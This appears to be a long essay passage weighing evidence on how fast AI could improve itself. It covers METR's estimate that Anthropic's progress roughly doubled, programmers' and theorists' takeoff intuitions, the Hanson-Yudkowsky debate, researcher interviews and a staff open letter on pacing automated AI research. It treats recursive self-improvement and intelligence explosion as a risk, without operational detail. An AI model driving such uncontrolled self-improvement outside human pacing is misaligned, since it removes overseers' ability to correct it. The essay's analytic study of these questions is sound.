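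AI progress can speed up much less than the researchers working on it. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power, and faster researchers don't add chips. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that software improvements and extra computing power have each supplied half of past progress, and that the rate at which software improves depends on the square root of research labour. If every researcher works four times as fast with the same chips, software improves twice as fast. The contribution of computing power is unchanged, so overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

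### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of an overall speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they reviewed employee surveys. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

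METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

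That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in the individual models' scores, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

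METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This estimate was subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

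Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other companies speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has a stronger case than it could print. He may be right, but METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

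### Staff estimates and the measured figure

In October 2026, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic cited in a risk report, for its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also pointed out that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

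Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the figure of 12, which refers to personal speedups, fits quite well with an overall speedup of about 2. If overall progress is twice as fast while computing power has grown at its usual rate, software must be improving about two and a half to three times as fast. Cotra rounds this to between two and three, to allow for doubts about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so she squares these numbers to get the speedup in labour, which gives a range of 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to roughly 10 to account for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up.

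The calculation shows that the staff could be right, but it is much weaker evidence that they are, because smaller personal speedups would also fit the measurements. The table uses the same simple model as before, in which software and computing power each supplied half of past progress. The middle column gives labour and experiments equal weight, as Cotra does. The last column gives labour a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed from company spending. Neither column allows for ideas getting harder to find.

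| Personal speedup | Overall speedup if labour has a weight of one half | Overall speedup if labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |

None of the four results would have surprised METR, so we can't tell from the measurement whether Anthropic's researchers work 4 or 12 times as fast with AI. If they work 4 times as fast, the polls were too high by a factor of 3.

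The personal speedup required also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised progress to about 1.7 times its old pace. In the equal-weights version of the model, this would take a personal speedup of about 6. Allowing for the ideas that researchers have already used up would raise that figure, perhaps to as much as 12, but nobody has measured how quickly they are using up ideas.

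### What the measurements can teach

Anthropic's staff can now compare their impressions with an outside estimate, which the programmers of 2025 could not do while they worked. This is still much weaker feedback than a chess player or a nurse learns from, because estimating a trend takes many months of new models and the result can change a good deal with the method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from early scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which rose well above Anthropic's previous trend. Progress appeared to have sped up 1.86 times if the new trend began with one earlier model and 4.28 times if it began with another, so the same scores could have seemed to confirm an employee's guess of either 2 or 4.

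People with access to the same data have also described it differently. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

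The figure also describes the whole company, while each employee's impression comes from their own work. To check a belief that AI makes them 12 times faster, a researcher would need to know what they would have achieved without it, and the company's test scores can't show that. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The researcher has good reason to believe this because they have worked both ways. They would find it much harder to tell how much the extra ideas improved the final model, since most of them may not have worked.

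Test scores are also a poor guide to the parts of research that depend on judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on publicly available models. In one task, AI had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, AI scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But AI was still improving exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check. An engineer who mostly does checkable work could accurately judge how much AI helps with that work and still badly misjudge how much it helps someone choosing what to research next.

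People also can't learn from experiencing the present speedup what r will be once they are out of the loop. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this judgment, so outsiders can't learn from it which obstacles the company has already run into.

Engineers could get better feedback on how much AI speeds them up. METR has proposed shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, and trials that assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. A company could run such trials on its own staff and have each person guess the result beforehand. After enough rounds, some of them might become good at judging how much AI helps with a given kind of task. But someone has to do the work without AI, which becomes more expensive as AI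 improves. The trials may also become less informative, because engineers who have not written code by hand for a year would probably be slower at it than they used to be, and the results would partly reflect that loss of skill.

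## Theorists and working programmers

Brian Tomasik, who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, suspected that people with long careers in software were less likely to expect a hard takeoff. He tested this with a chart on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), that plotted roughly how many years each person had worked on commercial software against how hard a takeoff they expected. The chart covered 16 people at first and later 23. On the whole, those with more years in software expected a softer takeoff.

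| Person | Commercial software experience by 2014 | Takeoff they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | None | Hard, though perhaps a century away |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | A word processor and a game, sold while he was at school | Hard, in "hours or seconds" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | About two and a half years | Hard |
| Ramez Naam | 13 years | Soft |
| Matt Mahoney, programmer | 30 years | Soft, over decades |
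| Dean Horak, software veteran | 37 years | Soft, with people and AI gradually merging |

Some people didn't fit the pattern. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov had no software experience but expected a soft takeoff. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student and now a well-known AI safety researcher, also expected a soft takeoff. Bill Gates had worked full-time at Microsoft for 33 years but thought AI would become extremely powerful very quickly once people figured out how to build it.

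### Why the chart can't settle the question

Many of the positions on the chart are guesses. Tomasik cut Gates's 33 years to about 20, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, because Gates had spent much of his time on business. He placed Elon Musk at the hard end only because Musk expected human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow. Ben Goertzel, who had led AI companies for over a decade, wrote in 2010 that a hard takeoff was possible but that he couldn't estimate the odds. In 2014 he wrote that AI would probably take a few years to get from slightly below human level to far above it. He called this a "semi-hard" takeoff, but it is soft by the usual definition.

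The choice of people is a bigger problem. Tomasik mostly included people whose views he already knew, and he had looked for the pattern because a few of them had suggested it to him. He left out the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose years in software he couldn't count, and suspected that Vinge would have been an exception. Fame probably distorts the sample too. A philosopher who expects a hard takeoff has a reason to write a book about it, while one who expects a soft takeoff may never mention the subject, and Tomasik would have heard only of the first. The opinions aren't independent either. Sam Altman had endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Gates largely agreed with Bostrom, so these three points on the chart may partly reflect a single argument.

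Anyone with 30 years in software is also at least middle-aged. In *Inverse relationship between belief in foom and years worked*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the chart, a reader looked up the birth years of nine of the people and found that the younger ones clearly tended to expect a harder takeoff, though the pattern was weaker in a larger group. Tomasik thought futurists fell into two rough camps. People around Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were mostly in their twenties and thirties, admired elegant mathematics, and thought a hard takeoff fairly likely. People in older transhumanist organisations were more impressed by messy, complex systems and leaned towards a soft takeoff. Experience, age, taste and social circle all vary together in this sample, and 23 people are far too few to separate their effects.

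Following the same people over time would be better, as another reader suggested. Tomasik himself had changed his mind in the previous year and come to think a soft takeoff fairly likely, but he did so because of things he read, not because of his experience as a programmer.

Tomasik put the chart together in a few hours and called it "not particularly trustworthy". Even a large random sample couldn't show who was right, though. It might show that programmers come to expect soft takeoffs, but not whether they have learned something true about software or merely picked up a bias. To find out, we have to look at what programmers learn from their work.

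### The case for programmers' pessimism

Programmers have seen many projects go wrong. "Long years in software do rigorously teach that complex things take long," one LessWrong commenter wrote, and they take longer than people expect even when people allow for this.

Another commenter, a professional programmer, pointed out that programmers already have experience of software improving software, because they apply almost every new tool to their own work first. Programming would be very easy by now if people still wanted the same programs, but they keep asking for more complicated ones, and about as many projects fail as before. Every few months the news reports a tool that will let anyone write programs, and ten years later companies pay professionals to untangle the results. The commenter therefore thought that AI near human level would have little advantage over human programmers, who would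 already be using whatever tools could help it.

Working programmers' experience meets most of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Programmers work on many projects and eventually find out whether each one was late, broken or successful. They have good reason to doubt anyone who says the next tool will change everything.

Yudkowsky accepts the lesson for ordinary projects. In his dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain*, one character asks whether software managers would say that their project differs from all others as much as a cat differs from a human. The other replies that such managers are fools. The disagreement is about whether self-improving AI is just another software project.

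Part of a takeoff forecast concerns an ordinary project. People still have to build the AI that can do all of AI research, even with more and more help from AI, and programmers are probably right to expect delays. But those delays are mainly a reason to expect the takeoff to begin later. They are much weaker evidence of how fast AI would improve once it was doing the research and getting better at it.

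### The case against it

The main objection is that programmers know how hard it is for people to improve software, but in 2014 none of them had worked with a machine that could program as well as they could. They could easily recall the difficulty but had trouble imagining such a machine. One reply in the LessWrong discussion is that the programmers understood one of the two things that matter and the theorists understood neither, yet the programmers were the ones accused of bias.

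The retort is fair, but understanding one of the two isn't enough, because the result depends on which is larger. One commenter used IQ as a rough measure of an AI's ability to do research. Suppose that each extra point takes 5 percent more work than the one before. The step from 200 to 201 then takes about 130 times as much work as the step from 100 to 101. If the early step took a day, and each point makes the AI 4 percent more productive, the later step takes just over two and a half days. At 6 percent, it takes about nine hours. A programmer might have an excellent feel for how quickly the work gets harder, but nobody in 2014 had the experience to tell whether each point would raise productivity by 4 percent or 6.

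The professional programmer in the discussion also thought that being made of code wouldn't necessarily make AI good at programming, just as being made of DNA doesn't make people genetic engineers. Someone replied that computers already had far better working memory than people and didn't get bored, so AI as clever as a person could check every line of a huge program. Someone else suggested that the first human-level AI might be a large neural network with an ordinary memory, which would have to keep notes as people do. Both were partly right, since the AI agents of 2026 are large neural networks that often keep notes in files but also read and write code much faster than people.

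The experienced programmers on Tomasik's chart didn't always argue from experience. Mahoney thought that automating all paid work would cost a quadrillion dollars, or decades of worldwide effort, and that mathematics ruled out self-improvement as a shortcut. Horak expected that by the time AI reached human level, people would have absorbed it into their own lives through implants and wearable devices. Neither theory is something people learn by writing commercial software, so the 30 or more years that each man spent in software don't make his theory more likely to be true.

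Programmers have continued to take this side since 2014. Steve Newman, who created Writely (later Google Docs), posts on LessWrong as snewman. After reading much of a long report by the takeoff forecaster Tom Davidson, he wrote that their two views were mostly compatible, but that he expected a slower takeoff and less from recursive self-improvement. He had at least compared his view with a detailed model, so readers can look for where the two disagree.

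### Being too close, and counting the wrong thing

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expected a hard takeoff once AI reached human level, told Tomasik that people can be too close to something to see the big picture. Uber drivers he asked about self-driving cars either said they weren't worried or didn't know what he was talking about, and rooms full of accountants stared at him blankly when he asked whether they saw blockchain as a threat.

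These examples don't really show that closeness blinds people. Driving a car doesn't teach anyone to judge how fast engineers will automate driving, so the drivers had no relevant knowledge. The accountants have not lost their jobs to blockchain. Programmers differ because they do work that AI is taking over and also know how software is built. They may misjudge AI, but they are better informed about it than the drivers were about self-driving cars.

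A LessWrong reader objected that years in software were the wrong thing to count. Goertzel was well to the right of Musk on the chart, but Musk had succeeded in several industries by making controversial bets on how technology would develop, while Goertzel's AI companies had failed. One of them, Webmind, had started at about the same time as Google with much the same products and research interests, so Goertzel had seen what would become valuable but couldn't build a successful business on it.

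The reader was right that results are better evidence of skill than years of experience. But Musk's results came from businesses such as electric cars and rockets, and they show skill at planning and carrying out engineering projects. He might deserve more trust than Goertzel on when a company will finish building something. That extra trust doesn't extend to predictions about what the thing would do if it could redesign itself.

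### Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about method

Theorists have examined one another's intuitions in public too. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff for about a month on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and several later exchanges. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI jumping far beyond human ability within weeks or hours.

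Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Hanson, too, expected economic growth to become very fast. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Hanson's rule was to test ideas on familiar cases first, and he illustrated it with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Companies often asked him whether these markets could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions with many similar forecasts and quick answers. For takeoff, he relied on concepts from growth economics, which researchers had spent decades comparing with data.

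One of Hanson's familiar cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this was close to an ideal opportunity for runaway improvement. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team.

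Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He wanted to reason from causes instead of from similar events. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he contrasts two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. Someone could observe that other people who drank it died. Or they could work out from Socrates's biochemistry that the poison would stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before.

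Yudkowsky's causal argument about AI begins with natural selection, which produced human brains. Those brains produced science, and science produced better tools, but people never used the tools to redesign their brains. Engelbart's tools, for example, helped his engineers, but the engineers went on thinking with the same brains. If an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking, its improvements would feed back into the thinking that produced them. Yudkowsky compared this to using the interest from a bond to buy more bonds. A bond that pays $10 a year pays a total of $30 over three years if the owner spends the interest, but the yearly payments grow if the owner reinvests it.

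Yudkowsky didn't think that an AI able to improve itself would necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. A compiler is a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, and some compilers also make the code more efficient. If programmers use such a compiler on its own code, it might become 50 percent faster once and then never improve again. He expected self-improving AI either to stall like this or to take off very fast, because growth at a pace comfortable for people would require a coincidence.

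Hanson compared this to the business plans of internet start-ups, which forecast slow sales at first and then a steep rise. A company could find that demand either stagnated or exploded in almost all its models, and then ask investors to bet on the explosion. But very few companies grow a thousandfold, and being able to write down a model of explosive growth is poor evidence that such growth will happen. Yudkowsky answered by citing Microsoft and Google as companies that had grown that way.

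Yudkowsky also applied Hanson's rule to Hanson's own model of economic growth with machine intelligence, in which machine workers became cheaper but didn't think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson would call it untested. Hanson replied that economists use a single quantity of labour to cover both the number of workers and how fast they think. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, since nine women can't have a baby in one month, and having a hundred times as many researchers doesn't achieve as much as giving the original researchers a hundred times as long.

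This was a good objection, because economists have tested their concepts on economies of human workers, and Hanson also had to judge how far those tests applied to machines. His rule reduces how much a theorist has to extrapolate but doesn't remove the need to do it. Hanson was fairly modest about his own extrapolation, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his historical series of growth jumps would not continue. Yudkowsky avoided numbers but said that he would be "downright indignant" if minds a million times faster than engineers made slower progress than the engineers had.

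Towards the end of their debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson both tried to trace where their confidence came from, and arrived at much the same question about how much of building AI comes down to a few powerful insights and how much is accumulated detail. Yudkowsky described exhausting himself on a walk as he tried to work out why he believed what he did about this. Hanson calculated that 20 insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He also said he saw endless variations on a few old designs in AI research. Both men's theories rested on an intuition about what AI research is like, which researchers might know from experience.

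### How their side predictions turned out

About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored whichever of the book's predictions events had since tested. The criterion was which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
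| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became standard | No | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Did progress depend mainly on better algorithms? | No, more on computing power and knowledge | Yes | Hanson |

The verdict was that Hanson had probably done a little better and that his rule looked like a good policy. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions because AI might still change a lot.

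The results don't divide neatly by method. Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike because other technologies, such as cars, had settled on standard designs, and here his rule worked well. But he based his hopes for Cyc on lessons that its creator, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had drawn from building an earlier program, so he went wrong by trusting an experienced builder. Yudkowsky was wrong about sharing partly because he had seen incompatible designs at AI conferences and expected that variety to last. He had criticised Kurzweil for extending a trend in much the same way. None of the five questions tests Yudkowsky's central claim about what happens when AI redesigns itself.

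### What corrects a theorist

Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of professions with reliable experts, which makes sense because a proof either works or has a faulty step that someone can point to. After many attempts, a mathematician can often sense which approach will succeed.

Economists who study growth get weaker feedback. They can compare a model with historical data, but several models may fit the same data. Yudkowsky's example was a theory in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. The theory fits the history of growth, but he argued that this comparison tests only its assumption that there are more ideas than people to pursue them. An economist could use the theory successfully for years and learn nothing about whether ideas arise that way.

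Takeoff theorists get most of their feedback from one another, which can work well for correcting mistakes in reasoning. Ord, for instance, showed in 2026 that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models had suggested, and the people who built those models can check his mathematics. With enough criticism like this, a theorist might develop a good sense of which assumptions a conclusion depends on. But critics can't teach a theorist which assumptions are true of a takeoff, because they haven't seen one either.

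Colleagues also give much less reliable feedback than a failed proof does. Three weeks into the debate, Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's scenario and added that he wouldn't be surprised if he had got it mostly or entirely wrong, since Hanson had done the same with his. Tomasik thought that people in the two camps he described often considered the other side too misguided for its work to be useful. A theorist in either camp will hear agreement mainly from people who already share their assumptions. This could make them more confident every year without making them more accurate, much as Hogarth's doctor grew confident in his typhoid diagnoses because he was spreading the disease himself.

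### "Do you have a real job?"

By 2026 many programmers had worked with AI that could write substantial programs, so people could no longer dismiss their pessimism by saying they had never used a capable one. Jim made a new version of the programmers' complaint when he asked whether Patel had a real job. He thought that people who used AI at work every day would no longer expect superintelligence by 2030.

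Patel joked that it was debatable whether he had a real job, and he agreed with much of what Jim said about the tools. He said AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks were only a small part of an industry that makes up about 1 percent of the economy. He had expressed such doubts before. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described how AI companies trained their models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He thought this made little sense if the models would soon be able to learn as people do.

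But Patel doesn't think AI has to be good at Jim's job for a takeoff to begin. Many results in AI research are easy to check, so AI could become very good at research while it remained poor at most other work. He expects such AI to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and AI would become good at jobs in general only as a result. If he is right, Jim might notice little at work until shortly before a very large change.

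This explains how Jim could be right about his job and wrong about takeoff. It also makes Patel's view harder to check, since disappointing results in ordinary work would no longer count against it. Sceptics would have to look at how AI does in research, including the parts that no computer can score. But if Jim's job involves vague instructions and changing goals, it has something in common with deciding what to research next, so AI's failures at it would still be some evidence that AI will struggle to run research without people.

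Jim didn't describe his job or say what AI got wrong, so readers can't tell how relevant his experience is. He could make it much more useful by choosing 20 tasks from his work and predicting how many each new model would complete before trying them on it. Patel could do the same with his video editor's tasks. After a few models, they would know who had the better sense of how quickly AI was improving at ordinary work, but not yet who was right about takeoff.

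## AI researchers in companies and in universities

AI researchers do the work that a takeoff would automate, and they get quick feedback on their experiments. These may be reasons to give their views on takeoff more weight than a programmer's or a theorist's. But AI researchers also disagree with one another, and which side they take depends partly on where they work.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

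For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss AI that automates AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

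Field and colleagues found seven of the participants through papers on the subject and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Some of the contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

Of the 25 researchers, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over the rest of the research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. So at least 11 expressed such doubts and still named automated research among the most severe and urgent risks.

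Participants also differed over whether there was a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Most researchers at the leading companies thought there was, though one expected slow, visible change and objected to talk of self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day. Academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Former company researchers had mixed views. The disagreement was mostly about when a takeoff could begin rather than how fast it would go.

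The study is better at showing what researchers think, and why, than how many of them think it. The sample wasn't random, and the 157 people who were invited but not interviewed may have had different views. Field and colleagues sought out people with contrary opinions, which is a good way to collect arguments but makes the percentages hard to interpret. Field worked out the categories alone, with no second person to check them, and Anthropic's model Claude helped sort the participants into clear-path and major-obstacle groups. With only seven company researchers and nine academics, moving one or two people between those groups would noticeably change the comparison.

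The interviews are also more than a year old. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Some of the academics may see fewer obstacles now.

### Why company researchers see fewer obstacles

Company researchers use new models before outsiders can, and they may soon have some models to themselves. Field and colleagues asked participants what companies would do with AI that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Much of the evidence about bottlenecks is private too. For example, to estimate the returns to research properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI that does research.

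Early access to models is a good reason to trust company researchers about what AI can do now and what it will probably do within months, but a much weaker reason to trust them about takeoff speed, because no company has private data on research that runs without people. If early access fully explained the disagreement, academics would adopt the company view soon after each model's release.

Another explanation is that company researchers have seen many objections proved wrong. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and the arguments people made then, which "just turned out to be false". This experience is close to real feedback. Someone who has heard many confident claims about what AI can't do, and seen most of them refuted within a year or two, has good reason to doubt the next one.

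But people may remember their opponents' failed predictions better than their own side's. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, recalls loud debates in 2023 and 2024 about the dangers of AI models that anyone can download. He writes in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the main dangers didn't arrive when people had forecast them. The past obstacles also fell while computing power was growing very fast. So this experience is some reason to trust company researchers when they say a particular obstacle won't last long, but they learned little from it about how fast progress would be with no obstacles left.

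Some company participants pointed out that strong believers often leave universities to join AI companies. This could produce a large difference in opinion even if nobody learned anything after joining, such as from seeing unreleased models. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 young researchers expect an intelligence explosion. If 30 percent of these believers and 10 percent of the others join AI companies, the companies get 90 believers and 70 others. Believers then make up 56 percent of company researchers and 25 percent of the rest.

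This kind of selection is no reason to trust or discount an individual's beliefs, because the people who joined may have had excellent reasons. But it does mean we can't assume that people inside the companies learned the majority view by working there. To find out what researchers learn from the work, someone would have to ask for their forecasts when they join and again two years later.

The same problem affects studies of people who worry about AI. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* notes that people who think human-level AI is far away have less reason to go into AI safety. The researchers whom Field and colleagues met through MATS may therefore have been unusually inclined to take an intelligence explosion seriously.

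The more sceptical participants mentioned money. AI companies depend on investors, who reward bold claims, while academics answer to reviewers. One participant, a start-up founder, said that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations. This is a stronger reason to discount what executives say in public than what researchers say in anonymous interviews, where they gain nothing by exaggerating. But people who hear the same claims at work every day may come to believe them.

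Financial motives are also easy to find on any side. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suggested in 2023 that some chief executives warn about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. If people can attribute both boasts and warnings to greed, that explanation doesn't help anyone decide which are true.

Academics also face pressure to express doubt. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture and "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being thought a crackpot. If academics would express doubt whatever the evidence was, we learn very little from their doubt, so these pressures are a reason to discount it.

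Field and colleagues attribute part of academics' scepticism to decades of broken promises about AI. That experience justifies doubting the next bold promise, but someone who doubts every promise hasn't learned to recognise the ones that will come true. Some academics also seem to have given the question little thought. The company researchers discussed recursive self-improvement regularly and said their leaders encouraged it, while one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it. Regular discussion should give company researchers better arguments, though it can't establish whether their forecasts are right.

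Company researchers are also partly forecasting their own plans. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company wants to build automated researchers. Its staff therefore know a lot about how hard the company will try, and believing it will succeed makes them try harder. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A forecast that helps make itself true is a poor test of judgment, as with Hogarth's typhoid doctor. But company researchers can't make takeoff fast just by planning for it, because its speed also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

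### Alarm inside the companies

Lambert thinks that the culture of the leading companies, and of the San Francisco AI scene around them, amplifies any worry about AI. He wrote in September 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already been very anxious a year earlier, and that they became more anxious after seeing thousands of AI agents work fairly productively in their own offices. He quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who complained of "bandwagoning" in the AI safety community. Ngo expected that people who predict an explosion within a few years would be wrong, but that progress would be fast enough to make them feel they had been right.

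Lambert explains how alarm could spread without new evidence, but that doesn't show the alarm is mistaken. He concedes that the companies may have seen frightening breakthroughs they haven't disclosed, but thinks it more likely that people are reacting to large numbers of agents. He says he is very uncertain. He also has technical reasons to expect slower progress, including diminishing returns to running more agents in parallel, and readers can judge these without knowing anything about San Francisco.

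Company employees answer that they are worried because of what they see. Many of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes their comments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, was writing code by hand a year earlier and now only gives Claude instructions.

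These are first-hand reports of a change at work, and METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before supports them. Working close to the research gives the signers good evidence for that part of their view. Joseph was much less definite about the future, saying "I’m not sure if or where it tops out". Working at the company had shown Joseph the acceleration so far, but not where it would end.

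Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of AI progress surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Someone whose forecasts keep turning out wrong doesn't yet have a skilled intuition for the pace of AI. But forecasts that are always too slow suggest that other people's forecasts based on similar reasoning may be too slow as well.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signers, 267 were anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, but so did a recruiter and an account executive, so the total includes people who aren't researchers.

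Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the letter unmistakably showed that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon. Several of the comments say this. But signing didn't commit anyone to a forecast of takeoff speed, and the letter stated that how much automation would accelerate progress was hard to predict. Jeremy Hadfield, a signer at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but thought it could become so within a couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. The letter strongly supports the claim that over a thousand people close to the work take rapid acceleration seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

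### Surveys on takeoff speed

Researchers have also asked about takeoff speed directly in surveys, which reach more people than interviews. In the best-known early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. They asked people to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was to greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent.

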